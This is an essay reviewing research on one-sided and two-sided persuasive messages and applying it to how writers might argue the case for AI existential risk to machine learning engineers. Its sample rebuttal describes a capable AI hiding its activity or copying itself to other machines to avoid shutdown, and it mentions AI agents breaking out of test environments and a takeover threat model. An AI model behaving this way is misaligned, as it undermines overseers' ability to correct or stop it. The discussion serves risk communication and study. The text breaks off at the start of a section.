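# Two-sided messages about AI risk: what happens when the case is presented together with skeptics' objections

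## What a two-sided message is, and why it is proposed for AI risk

A two-sided message argues for a conclusion and also states arguments against it, while a one-sided message gives only the arguments in favor. For example, an editorial is two-sided if it supports a new bridge but admits that the bridge will be expensive. Researchers in psychology and communication have compared the two forms since 1945, beginning with an experiment on radio talks for American soldiers. Later studies have covered topics ranging from advertising to teenage drinking.

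Anyone who writes about AI existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity, faces the same choice. Some well-known computer scientists publicly say the idea is mistaken. A writer who takes the risk seriously can include their objections or leave them out, and it isn't obvious which will persuade more people, especially when the readers build AI systems for a living.

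### One argument in three forms

A writer who mentions an objection still has to decide whether to answer it. A refutational two-sided message states objections and answers them. A nonrefutational two-sided message states objections and leaves them unanswered. Take a short argument about AI risk and a familiar objection to it, "we can always turn it off". The one-sided form might run:

> AI companies are building systems that pursue goals for long stretches with little supervision. Nobody has a reliable way to make sure those goals are the ones people intended. A system that is more capable than we are and pursues the wrong goal could permanently take control of the future from us. Researchers should treat that as a serious risk.

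The nonrefutational form adds one sentence:

> AI companies are building systems that pursue goals for long stretches with little supervision. Nobody has a reliable way to make sure those goals are the ones people intended. A system that is more capable than we are and pursues the wrong goal could permanently take control of the future from us. Some people object that we can always turn such a system off. Researchers should still treat losing control as a serious risk.

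The refutational form adds the objection and a rebuttal, which is the message's answer to it:

> AI companies are building systems that pursue goals for long stretches with little supervision. Nobody can reliably ensure that those goals are the ones people intended. A system more capable than we are, working toward the wrong goal, could permanently take control of the future from us. Some people object that we can always turn it off. But a system cannot reach its goal once it is off, so a capable one would have a reason to hide what it was doing, or to copy itself to other machines, before anyone tried to turn it off. Researchers should take this risk seriously.

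Readers of the nonrefutational form learn that the writer knows the objection and still holds the conclusion, but they have to work out why for themselves. The refutational form gives readers a reason, which they may or may not find good.

### Agreement, credibility and resistance

After an engineer reads the refutational version, a researcher could ask whether the engineer now thinks the risk is serious. This would measure agreement with the conclusion, which is roughly what people mean when they call a message persuasive.

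The researcher could instead ask whether the writer seems competent, honest and fair. This measures credibility, which the engineer can rate highly while still thinking the conclusion is wrong. O'Keefe pooled the experiments on the subject in 1999 and found that advertisements that admitted a drawback and left it unanswered gained more credibility than one-sided advertisements but sold the product no better. Some experiments measure only credibility. *The impact of refutation on credibility* tested messages against binge drinking and marijuana on 853 teenagers, and found that answering objections earned more credibility than leaving them unanswered. The experiment did not set out to measure whether the teenagers changed their minds about drinking.

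A new belief's resistance is tested only when someone later challenges it, as when the engineer goes back to work and a colleague says that anyone could just pull the plug. To measure resistance, a researcher has to attack the conclusion after the first message and then ask about agreement again. Psychologists call it inoculation when showing people weakened counterarguments and refuting them in advance makes a belief more resistant to later attack. A refutational message could persuade people no better than a one-sided one at first and still produce a longer-lasting belief, so a study that measures agreement only right after the message would miss the benefit.

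### How researchers measure the difference

Researchers often express the difference in persuasiveness between two forms of a message as an effect size, the correlation r. Zero means no difference, and positive values here favor the two-sided form. If 100 people read each version and half of the 200 end up agreeing with the conclusion, an r of 0.10 means that 55 of the two-sided readers agree and 45 of the one-sided readers do. A gap of that size is fairly typical. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 30 choices that a persuader might face, such as telling a story or using humor, and the median of their average effects was about 0.10. Because r describes only the gap between two versions, two messages that both convince nearly everyone will have an r close to zero.

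O'Keefe and Hoeken had 107 comparisons of two-sided with one-sided messages, with 20,111 participants. The average r was −0.002, which is almost zero, and its 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true average probably lies, ran from −0.035 to 0.030. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect of the next similar study is expected to fall, was far wider, from −0.277 to 0.273. Among the 200 imaginary readers, the low end would mean that about 36 of the two-sided readers agree, compared with 64 of the one-sided readers, and the high end would mean the reverse. So the choice could matter a good deal in a particular case, even though the average effect is near zero, and a writer can't tell from the average which kind of message would do better.

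One possible reason for such a spread is a moderator, a feature of the audience or the message that changes the size or direction of an effect. If messages with a rebuttal had an r of 0.10 and messages without one had an r of −0.10, an equal mixture of the two would average zero, and the presence of a rebuttal would be the moderator. The reader's education or prior opinion of the conclusion could also be a moderator. However, moderators have given writers little guidance. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated 93 averages, across many kinds of message choice, for studies that shared one such audience or message feature. In 90 of them, the prediction interval still included both positive and negative values.

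In their data, messages with more evidence were also more persuasive than messages with less, by an average r of 0.225. This was one of only two choices among the 30 whose prediction interval was entirely above zero. That matters for the three versions above, because the refutational version of the AI argument is longer than the one-sided version and adds a reason for worry, that a capable system might work to stay switched on. If the refutational version persuaded more readers, the added reason might be the cause, and the writer's openness about the objection might have had no effect.

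### The case for concern, and the researchers who reject it

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts set out the basic case in three steps in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). First, if people build AI systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, those systems will probably be goal-directed, because goal-directed systems are useful to their owners and because training may produce them even when nobody intends it. Second, their goals will probably be very bad for humans, because nobody knows how to give a powerful system a specific goal, and most goals give a system a reason to control resources that people also need. Third, such systems could take control of the future from humans, either quickly, by improving themselves, or slowly, by accumulating money and power. People inside the leading AI companies now express versions of this worry. Jakub Pachocki,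 OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI that improves itself within a few years and thinks that no one is prepared for the consequences, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's paraphrase in *An Alien Mind* (2026).

Other prominent researchers reject the case. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio are deeply worried, but LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that AI wiping out humanity did not worry him "at all". When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, LeCun blamed the engineers whose insecure test environments had let them out. In Seoul that October, as Park Ji-eun (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction"*,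 he added that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that progress comes gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system will appear overnight. Andrew Ng, who helped start the research team Google Brain, called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" in an interview described by Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. In 2023 Ng had put the chance of extinction from AI at roughly one in 10 million over a century. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue against treating it as something like a separate species. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence published that February, says that some experts find a loss of control over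 AI implausible, while others find it likely enough to deserve attention because the outcome could be so severe.

### Why a writer might raise the objections

The proposal to answer skeptics openly rests on a guess about technical readers, meaning people who do machine learning research or engineering, whether or not they work on safety. They are educated, many of them doubt the conclusion, and they already know arguments against it. Interviewers have collected a long list of these arguments from machine learning researchers. Such a reader, going through the one-sided version above, would think "We can always turn it off" at about the third sentence, but the text never addresses that objection. The reader may conclude that the writer has never heard it and so doesn't know the subject, or has heard it and left it out, as an advocate would. Either explanation makes the writer less credible,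 and the objection is still unanswered when the reader reaches the end. Stating it fairly would remove both suspicions, and a good rebuttal would answer it when the reader wanted an answer.

Some people do distrust advocacy about AI risk. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", referring to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Ng thinks that the industry stokes fear to win publicity and shape regulation. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post warning that AI could kill everyone. According to Constantin, it reached 150 million views, and within days tech workers had turned its format into a joke. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) responded more carefully in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Marcus accepted that AI carries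 many real risks but rejected extinction by 2030. He judged some of Coxon's claims true and others speculative, and complained that the media rarely make this distinction. A reader like Marcus might well give credit to a writer who had already made it.

These reactions support the proposal less than they seem to. LeCun and Ng are public figures with settled positions, and a working engineer who has doubts but hasn't staked a reputation on them may read such a message quite differently. LeCun and Ng also object to the motive behind the warnings. Someone who believes that a company warns of extinction to keep competitors out will not be reassured by a paragraph about off switches, and may see it as a more skillful part of the same campaign.

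### Why a writer might leave them out

A writer could also worry that the message will teach people the objections. Someone who had never thought of the objection that we can always turn an AI off might read it in the two-sided version, find it sensible, and forget the answer. The closest evidence comes from research on correcting false claims. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 samples with 6,878 participants, found that corrections had large effects but that the false claims still influenced people considerably. The remaining influence was between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another). It was stronger when people had come up with their own reasons to support the claim, somewhat as an engineer does who reads "we can always turn it off" and immediately pictures the power cable.

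The comparison is loose because those experiments dealt with misinformation, whereas the skeptics' objections are arguments in a live dispute, and some of them may be right. A reader who gives up a weak argument because of a sound objection is no worse off, even if the writer has lost a supporter. Research on corrections also gives some support for rebutting objections. Walter and Murphy's *How to Unring the Bell*, another meta-analysis, found that rebuttals reduced belief in misinformation more than advance warnings did, though corrections worked less well in politics and marketing than in health. AI risk looks more like politics because it involves companies and regulators.

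A rebuttal can also lead readers to a better objection than the one it answers. The reply about the off switch assumes a system that pursues its goal so consistently that it will protect itself to reach it. Grace, who wrote down the three-step case mainly to list the holes in it, doubts this assumption. Grace suggests that a system might reliably tidy a house by following a huge number of fixed responses to situations, without ever searching for new ways to tidy it. Such a system would have no particular reason to resist being switched off. The two-sided message introduces this doubt to readers who have never heard either objection, though a specialist may have thought of it years ago.

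## How prior opinion and education change the effect

The usual advice is to give two-sided messages to people who disagree with you or are well educated, and one-sided messages to everyone else. This advice comes from the 1945 experiment on American soldiers, and it seems to suit technical readers, who are often both well educated and opposed to the message. But the experiment supports the advice less firmly than later summaries suggest.

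### The Army experiment of April 1945

Early in 1945 the US Army thought that its soldiers were too optimistic about an early end to the war and that their morale was suffering for it. It ordered its staff to impress on the troops how much fighting remained. The psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield used the order to test whether a message should include opposing arguments, which the producers of Army programs often debated. Some producers thought that opposing arguments only raise doubts. Others thought that listeners who disagree will rehearse their own arguments and resent a speaker who ignores those arguments.

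The researchers prepared two radio programs in which a commentator analyzed the Pacific war and concluded that it would last at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided program ran for 15 minutes and covered the distances and supply problems in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles, the large part of its army that the Americans had not yet fought, and the determination of its people. The two-sided program repeated all of this and added four minutes on American advantages, such as naval superiority, Japan's shipping losses and the damage expected from a growing air war. The commentator mentioned each advantage where it was relevant and did not dispute it, but argued that the war would be long even so. This makes the program closer to a nonrefutational message than to a refutational one.

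In each of eight training companies, one platoon heard the one-sided program, another heard the two-sided program, and a third heard neither, as a control. The men filled in one questionnaire in the first week of April and another a week later, straight after the program. To stop them from suspecting an experiment, the researchers presented the first questionnaire as a general War Department survey and the second as a chance to comment on the program. Both were anonymous, so the researchers matched each man's two forms by details such as date of birth and years of schooling. The final sample was 625 men from 24 platoons, with 214 for each program and 197 controls.

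In the main question, the researchers asked each man for his best guess at how long the Pacific war would last after V-E Day. They counted a man as having changed his mind if his guess moved by half a year or more. To calculate the "net effect", they subtracted the percentage of men who moved to a shorter estimate from the percentage who moved to a longer one. They then subtracted the same figure for the control group, because war news might have changed opinions that week without any program. For example, if 55% of a group lengthened their estimates and 10% shortened them, while 12% of the controls lengthened theirs and 8% shortened them, the net effect would be 45 minus 4, or 41 points.

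Across the whole sample, the two programs did about equally well. Differences appeared when the researchers divided the men by their first estimate and by schooling. In the table, "opposed" men had first expected a war of less than two years, and men "in favor" had expected two years or more.

| Soldiers | One-sided: net effect | Two-sided: net effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All opposed | 36 | 48 | +12 |
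| All in favor | 52 | 23 | −29 |
| All non-graduates of high school | 46 | 31 | −15 |
| All high school graduates | 35 | 49 | +14 |
| Non-graduates, opposed | 44 | 51 | +7 |
| Non-graduates, in favor | 64 | −3 | −67 |
| Graduates, opposed | 30 | 44 | +14 |
| Graduates, in favor | 39 | 54 | +15 |

The usual advice comes from the top four rows, but the bottom four change its meaning. Among graduates, the two-sided program did better regardless of prior opinion, by 14 points with opposed men and 15 with men who already agreed. Among opposed men, schooling made only a small difference. The one-sided program did better in only one subgroup, non-graduates who already expected a long war, but its lead there was very large. That subgroup lowers the two-sided figures for all men who already agreed and for all non-graduates.

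Only about one soldier in four had expected a long war, and about half of those had not finished high school, so the −3 and the 64 each rest on about 30 men. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield warned that the results for the small subgroups were very unstable, but added that a gap as large as 67 points would arise by chance less than one time in 100. That calculation treats the men as independent, although whole platoons heard the programs together and presumably talked about the war. It also applies to the most striking of four subgroups, which the researchers picked out after seeing the results.

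The figures that matter most for a skeptical or educated audience are weaker still, and the researchers reported no such test for them. If one man in ten in each group shifted toward expecting a shorter war, then by a rough calculation chance alone would produce a gap as large as the 12 points among opposed men, or the 14 points among graduates, about one time in eight. The experiment is decent evidence that a two-sided message need not put off doubters, but it doesn't reliably show how much such a message helps with them.

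The program's conclusion also turned out to be wrong. Japan surrendered in August 1945, about three months after V-E Day, so the soldiers who had expected a short war were right. In each subgroup, the more persuasive version of the program therefore misled more soldiers.

### The argument both programs left out

Soldiers rated the two-sided program lower than the one-sided program on its handling of the facts. Of those who heard the two-sided version, 54% said it did a good job of giving the facts, against 61% for the one-sided version, and 42% said it took all the important facts into account, against 48%. The researchers had assumed that men would find the two-sided program more impartial and authoritative, and that this would help to persuade them.

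The explanation seems to be that neither program mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan, because the Army could take no public position on the matter. Less than a week before the soldiers heard the programs, the Soviet government announced that it would not renew its nonaggression pact with Japan, which made Russian help the best-known reason to expect a short war. Asked on the questionnaire what important facts the program had left out, 23% of the men who had heard the two-sided program named Russia, compared with 13% of those who had heard the one-sided program. The gap was wider among better-educated men.

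Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield then divided the men who had expected a short war according to whether they were counting on a great deal of Russian help. Among those who were, 37% said that the two-sided program gave the facts well, compared with 53% for the one-sided program. Among those who were not, the two-sided program did slightly better, by 61% to 56%. This is consistent with an earlier trial in March, before the Soviet announcement, in which 347 infantrymen heard the two programs and rated the two-sided one as more complete.

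The omission may also have made the two-sided program less persuasive. Among men who expected a short war and were not counting on Russia, it beat the one-sided program by 16 points, 52 to 36. Among those who were counting on Russia, it won by only 7, 43 to 36. Each of these four groups had between 66 and 86 men, and chance could easily produce the difference between 16 and 7, so the evidence that the omission hurt persuasion is weaker than the evidence that it hurt the program's reputation. The men who were counting on Russia rated the two-sided program as distinctly less complete than the one-sided program, but they accepted its conclusion at least as often, so an impression of having heard the whole story can't be what made it work with them.

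The researchers concluded that listeners accept an openly one-sided talk as the case for one point of view and do not hold the missing arguments against it. But once a speaker starts to cover both sides, listeners expect to hear every important objection they know of, and the talk may "boomerang" if one is missing. If they are right, an essay on AI risk that answers the objection that an AI can be switched off, but ignores the one its readers find most convincing, could look worse than an essay that answers no objections.

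Later accounts of the experiment have tended to repeat the rule about opposed and educated audiences but leave out the one about omissions. Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, a textbook chapter on persuasion, described the soldiers' prior opinions and schooling in some detail but did not mention Russia or the low ratings for completeness. Cohen did warn against leaving out well-known facts, but based that warning on a different experiment.

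### Later tests of prior opinion

Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis, which pooled the experiments available by then, separated audiences that initially opposed the message from those that favored it. With opposed audiences the average r was 0.082, a small advantage for two-sided messages. In the earlier example of 100 readers for each version, that is about 54 people agreeing instead of 46. With favorable audiences it was 0.002, or no difference. The result for opposed audiences matches the 1945 Army experiment. The result for favorable audiences does not, because the Army experiment suggested that raising objections with people who already agree makes a message clearly less effective. In both groups, results also varied between experiments by more than chance would explain, so prior opinion can't be the only factor in which form works better.

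The effect of prior opinion is also hard to separate from the effect of knowledge, because people who oppose a conclusion usually know some arguments against it, while people who favor it often know fewer. A difference between opposed and favorable audiences might therefore come mostly from what they know. At least two sets of experiments separated the two effects by giving people the objections first.

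### Objections the audience already knows

John Weston's 1967 doctoral thesis at Michigan State University, *Argumentative Message Structure and Prior Familiarity as Predictors of Source Credibility*, reports an experiment with 240 business students on civil defense against nuclear attack, a topic most of them knew little about. In the first session, each student read arguments on two of three issues (fallout, firestorms and recovery after an attack). Half read arguments for the government's program and half read arguments against it, and on average they adopted the side they had read. A week later they read a message that argued the opposite. By then they were all in the position of a skeptical audience, and Weston knew which objections each student had already read.

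The second message came in six versions, three one-sided and three refutational. The refutational versions gave a weakened paraphrase of the opposing argument on each issue and then answered it. Each form had one version that covered only one of the two issues the student knew, one that covered both, and one that covered both plus an unfamiliar third issue. Weston measured how far attitudes moved toward the new message, on a scale where 6 was the largest possible change.

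| Issues covered | One-sided | Refutational two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two familiar issues | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Both familiar issues | 0.64 | 1.01 |
| Both familiar issues and an unfamiliar one | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The refutational message was most effective when it answered exactly the objections the students already had. Adding an objection that was new to them cut its effect by more than half, even though the message answered that objection too. This directly supports the worry that a writer can teach readers an objection and then fail to convince them it is wrong. The one-sided message was almost as effective when it took up the unfamiliar issue, presumably because it gave students no new argument for their own side.

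The top two rows do not clearly confirm the Army's rule about omissions, because both messages fell by about the same amount when they covered only one familiar issue: the refutational message from 1.01 to 0.59, and the one-sided message from 0.64 to 0.14. Dropping an issue in this experiment also removed one of the message's own arguments along with the objection, and the loss of the argument could account for the whole decline. The soldiers' programs allow a cleaner comparison, because both omitted the same fact about Russia and only one was presented as covering the other side. The evidence that an omission weakens a two-sided message more than a one-sided message therefore still comes mainly from the soldiers.

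Weston had predicted that the refutational message would succeed because students would find its source more honest and competent. The ratings showed no detectable difference, but the message was still more persuasive. The soldiers who missed Russia had also moved toward the conclusion without thinking more highly of the speaker.

An earlier experiment by Donald Thistlethwaite and Joseph Kamenetzky (1955) had similar results. According to Cohen's summary, facts for the other side reduced attitude change when the audience had not heard them before, but leaving out well-known facts also weakened the message. R. Glen Hass and Darwyn Linder then reversed the effect within a single experiment, the last of three in *Counterargument availability and the effects of message structure on persuasion* (1972). They gave some of their 150 participants arguments against a proposal on an unfamiliar issue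 and gave the others none. Among people who had the arguments, a message that acknowledged them at the start persuaded more than one that acknowledged them at the end or never mentioned them. Among people who did not have them, acknowledging them at the start persuaded less than either alternative.

In earlier studies, Hass and Linder expected that acknowledging objections early would make a message more persuasive to students who knew in advance that someone would try to persuade them. It made the message less persuasive, in a first group of 84 students and again in a second group of 134. They traced the problem to the passage meant to acknowledge the objections, which was really an inadequate attempt to refute them. They concluded that a bare acknowledgment or a proper refutation may make a message more persuasive, but that a poor refutation may strengthen the audience's resistance. A skeptical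 engineer who reads a weak answer to a good objection may become more confident in their skepticism, having seen the best answer the writer could give.

The findings on familiarity are more consistent than those on prior opinion, and easier to interpret because Weston, like Hass and Linder, decided which students would know which objections. But the studies were small, and the students had little reason to care about the topics. Weston's students had held their opinion on civil defense for a week, whereas an engineer may have been defending an opinion on AI risk to friends, and perhaps in public, for ten years.

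### People with strong convictions

Mengran Xu and Richard Petty have studied people who hold their opinions more firmly. In *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for Morally Based Attitudes* (2021), they gave people messages that argued against their views, and asked how far each view rested on moral conviction and how open the person was to reconsidering it. The stronger the moral basis of a view, the less open people were after a one-sided message. That link disappeared with two-sided messages, according to *People on opposite sides*, an account of the work from the British Psychological Society. This held whether the public was evenly divided on the issue or mostly on one side.

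The acknowledgment had to be fair. In a follow-up study, the two-sided message included only feeble opposing arguments, such as the complaint that guns are bad because they make upsetting loud noises. BPS reported that this message worked no better than a one-sided one. Hass and Linder's messages had failed because they answered the objection weakly, whereas here the objections themselves were weak, and the writer had chosen them to be easy to dismiss.

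People also hold on to opinions for reasons other than moral conviction. A machine learning researcher, for example, may reject AI existential risk because they are very sure how the technology works. Xu and Petty (2022), in *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes*, ran three more studies, with 963 people in all, on topics that were not especially moral. The first used four measures of how strongly people held their opinions, including how certain they felt. The stronger the opinion, the better two-sided messages did compared with one-sided ones. A second, preregistered study found the same thing, and a third extended it to opinions rooted in political identity. Xu and Petty concluded that the effect came more from people's appreciation that the speaker had acknowledged their view than from any improved opinion of the speaker.

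That conclusion helps explain the older results. The soldiers and Weston's students moved toward a two-sided message without rating it or its author more highly. This is puzzling if two-sided messages work by making the speaker look honest, but less so if people argue back less when someone has recognized what they think. None of the older studies measured appreciation, so this explanation is a guess.

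These results suggest that people with the firmest objections to the case for AI risk might respond best to having those objections acknowledged, while mildly doubtful readers might barely notice. This is a little surprising, since firm skeptics seem the hardest to persuade. But being open to reconsidering a position is far from changing it. An engineer might finish a two-sided essay willing to hear more about AI risk and still think, for the same reasons as before, that the risk is negligible. Xu and Petty's measure of openness would detect that shift, but a question about the belief itself, like the Army's question about the length of the war, would not.

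### From a high school diploma to a doctorate

The usual advice about education is supported by much less evidence than the advice about prior opinion. It rests on a comparison between soldiers who had graduated from high school, about half of them, and those who had not. Education was not randomly assigned, and graduates must have differed from the others in many ways, including how much war news they read.

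Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield expected educated men to respond better to a two-sided program. According to Cohen, they reasoned that less educated men might accept a strong one-sided argument without thinking of objections. If that is right, a researcher with a doctorate should respond to a two-sided message at least as well as a high school graduate, since much of a researcher's job is raising objections to other people's arguments. The soldiers' answers about Russia fit this explanation, because the better-educated men were more likely to notice what the two-sided program had left out. But the answers would fit equally well if schooling mattered only because educated men knew more about the war. In that case, a doctorate helps predict a reader's response only if the reader knows the debate about AI risk.

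Many educated readers do not know the debate about AI risk well. Someone who trains models to forecast the weather can have a doctorate in machine learning and never have heard Grace's suggestion that a capable system might work without pursuing any goal consistently. Under the education rule, this person should get both sides. Based on the experiments on familiarity, the writer should answer the objection about the off switch, which this person will know, but mentioning Grace's objection could reduce agreement. Where the two rules conflict, the evidence about familiarity is better, because the researchers controlled what people knew. That evidence only concerns what wins agreement, and a writer may have other reasons to tell readers about a good objection.

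Experts also differ from educated laypeople because they can check the answer. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, compared people by how much they could recall about the topic of a message. Those who could recall little found long messages more persuasive than short ones, apparently because they judged by appearances. People with moderate knowledge behaved much like those with a lot. Two-sided messages are usually longer than one-sided ones (the Army's was four minutes longer), so length might explain some of their effect on uninformed readers. A machine learning researcher who reads a paragraph about whether a model could copy itself to another computer is more likely than they are to ask whether it is correct.

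The soldiers could not do much checking of that kind. They were trainees, most of whom had presumably never seen the Pacific, and their schooling had taught them little about Japanese stockpiles. An officer who had spent three years moving supplies across the Pacific would have been a closer match for a machine learning researcher. He would already have known the American advantages, and would have noticed if the commentator got the shipping losses wrong. The results for high school graduates give some reason to think that this officer would have preferred the two-sided program if it was accurate. They can't show how he would have reacted if it contained a mistake that only an expert would catch.

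## What a rebuttal adds, at once and later

The audience's prior opinion and schooling leave much of the variation between experiments unexplained, and a writer can do little about either. In the 1980s, researchers who pooled the experiments began to look at the message instead, particularly at whether it answered the objections it raised.

### Two opposite effects that average to zero

Allen's 1991 meta-analysis of 26 studies found an average r of 0.041, slightly in favor of two-sided messages. On average, two-sided messages did better than one-sided ones in the 19 studies where they answered the objections (refutational messages, r = 0.076), but worse in the six where they did not (nonrefutational messages, r = −0.060). The gap between these averages, 0.136, is wider than the gap of 0.080 that Allen found between opposed and favorable audiences.

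Allen's decision to count the Army's 1945 program as refutational is debatable, because its commentator never disputed the American advantages. But refutational messages would still have the higher average if the program were moved to the nonrefutational group. The Army's two programs did about equally well across the whole sample, so the move would raise the refutational average a little and pull the nonrefutational average toward zero.

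More importantly, none of the experiments in Allen's pool compared all three forms. The refutational and nonrefutational messages came from different studies, with different topics, audiences and writers, any of which could have produced the gap. In a better test, researchers write the same argument in all three forms and assign readers to the forms at random. Allen and several colleagues published such a test in 1990, *Testing a model of message sidedness*. Refutational messages persuaded more than one-sided messages, which persuaded more than nonrefutational ones. This order was consistent across the test's 17 messages, so one unusually clever rebuttal can't explain the result.

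O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis, about four times the size of Allen's, found the same pattern. O'Keefe's later paper *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives the split: an average r of 0.08 across 42 studies of refutational messages, and −0.05 across 65 studies of nonrefutational ones. These are also the data behind O'Keefe and Hoeken's overall average of −0.002, which follows almost directly from the split:

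(42 × 0.08 + 65 × (−0.05)) ÷ 107 ≈ 0.001

The small remaining difference comes from rounding and from how the meta-analysis weights each study. The overall average therefore depends partly on how many studies of each kind researchers happened to run. If they had run 65 studies with rebuttals and 42 without, the same two effects would have averaged about 0.03, and a textbook might say that two-sided messages work slightly better. In these data, whether mentioning an objection helps or hurts depends on whether the writer rebuts it.

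Unanswered objections did not hurt advertisements in O'Keefe's data, but they did weaken messages on other subjects. The −0.05 combines the two, so it probably understates how much an unanswered objection would weaken an essay on AI risk. The effect is still unlikely to be large. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated 214 averages for studies that shared two features of the audience or message, 28 of them about two-sided messages, and none was lower than −0.071.

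### What the difference is worth to one writer

Suppose half of the people who read a one-sided essay agree with it afterward. An r of 0.08 means about 58% would agree after reading a refutational version, and an r of −0.05 means about 45% would agree after reading a nonrefutational one. If a writer has already decided to mention the objection, answering it would therefore lead roughly 13 more readers in every hundred to agree.

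O'Keefe and Hoeken illustrate the size of such effects with the IQ scale. If persuasiveness were scored on that scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, an r of 0.10 would be a difference of three points, and a refutational message would score about two and a half points higher than a one-sided one. Even these figures may be too high, because studies that find no difference are less likely to be published and included in a meta-analysis.

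The wide prediction interval in O'Keefe and Hoeken's data implies that the true effect varies between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.14. By a rough calculation, whether a message answers the objections explains only about a fifth of the variance between studies. If the rest affects both kinds of message equally, the effect of a new message that answers objections could be anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.33. About a quarter of such messages would persuade fewer people than their one-sided counterparts, and about a third of messages that leave objections unanswered would persuade more people than theirs.

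Nobody knows where most of the remaining variation comes from. Some of it presumably reflects the quality of the rebuttals and how well they fit the audience, but O'Keefe and Hoeken point out that meta-analysts mostly study features that are easy to code from a research report. The presence of a rebuttal is much easier to record than its quality.

They advise persuaders to choose the kind of message that is more likely to work, without expecting much from it. That suits an organization that publishes 50 essays, because about three in four would benefit and the gains should outweigh the losses. A researcher who writes a single essay has about a one in four chance of doing worse than with a one-sided version, and would never know, since nobody sees how that version would have done.

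### Leaving the answer to an intelligent reader

According to O'Keefe, raising an objection without answering it fails because it gives the audience a reason to disagree.

Writers who address machine learning researchers should probably spell out the answer to "we can always turn it off," even if it seems so obvious that doing so looks condescending, or if they expect researchers to enjoy working it out. People have long made the same argument for leaving out a message's main conclusion, and experiments do not support it. Across 17 studies, O'Keefe found that messages were more persuasive when they stated their conclusion openly, by an average r of about 0.10. The benefit was no smaller for educated audiences or for audiences that already agreed. In another 18 studies, messages that spelled out their premises and supporting information did better than messages that left some of it unsaid,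 by about 0.14.

Those studies varied conclusions and supporting arguments, so they apply to rebuttals only by analogy. But they give no reason to think that clever readers prefer messages that leave gaps. If a message doesn't answer the question of whether we could switch an AI off, a researcher may well answer it themselves, and could just as easily decide that we can.

Recent studies of health messages mostly find that answering objections helps, though less reliably than the averages suggest. In *Re-Routing Persuasion*, Conlin, Kumble and colleagues gave American adults who had not been vaccinated against COVID-19 either a one-sided message in favor of vaccination or a refutational "conversion" message, in which someone explains why they gave up their earlier view. The conversion messages produced more favorable attitudes toward vaccination but did not directly reduce people's resistance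 to getting vaccinated. The rebuttal may not account for all of this effect, because a convert may be persuasive simply for having changed sides. An essay by a researcher who used to dismiss AI risk would have the same advantage, so it would be hard to tell how much of its effect came from its answers to objections.

*How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, a 2026 paper on health misinformation, describes findings that refutational corrections can work especially well with people who firmly believe the false claim, partly because they appreciate that the source has acknowledged their view. Xu and Petty found something similar for strongly held opinions. For subjects such as e-cigarettes and the HPV vaccine, though, which form of correction works better seems to depend on people's experience, their involvement and the format of the correction.

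### Rebuttals and evidence

A writer with room for one more paragraph could answer an objection or add evidence for the conclusion. Based on O'Keefe and Hoeken's figures, adding evidence seems to be the better choice.

| Choice | Average r | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Refutational instead of one-sided | 0.08 | 42 |
| Stronger instead of weaker arguments | 0.190 | 13 |
| More instead of less evidence | 0.225 | 31 |

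The figure for stronger arguments, 0.190, largely shows that an argument that persuaded one group tends to persuade the next. O'Keefe explains in *The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations* (2010) that in much of this research, experimenters identify strong arguments by testing a batch in advance to see which ones persuade people who read them closely. They then use those arguments in the experiment and find that strong arguments persuade more. The figure doesn't show how to construct a strong argument, but it is a good reason to test several rebuttals on a few engineers before choosing one.

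The figure for evidence is more useful because its prediction interval runs from 0.040 to 0.395, so adding evidence is very likely to help, whereas adding a rebuttal is not. A writer can often do both. "A capable system would have a reason to avoid being switched off" answers the objection with reasoning alone. The writer could add evidence by also reporting an experiment on how AI systems behave when someone tries to shut them down. The two benefits might not add up to 0.3. O'Keefe and Hoeken found no direct tests of combined message features, and in related research on changing people's behavior, combinations have done better than single methods, worse, or about the same.

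The quality of the rebuttal probably matters more to technical readers than to most people in these experiments. In a 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, which O'Keefe describes, people with little at stake in a proposal responded mainly to whether its source was an expert, while people with a lot at stake responded mainly to the quality of the arguments. A machine learning researcher reading that their own field may be dangerous presumably has a lot at stake. If so, a good rebuttal could help more than the average suggests, and a bad one could do more damage, as Hass and Linder's inadequate refutations did with their students.

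### The second broadcast

Most of the studies behind these averages measured agreement shortly after people saw a message. Irving Janis and Arthur Lumsdaine, who was one of the psychologists behind the Army experiment, tested what happens when the audience later hears from the other side. They published the results in 1953 in *Resistance to "Counterpropaganda" Produced by One-Sided and Two-Sided "Propaganda" Presentations*.

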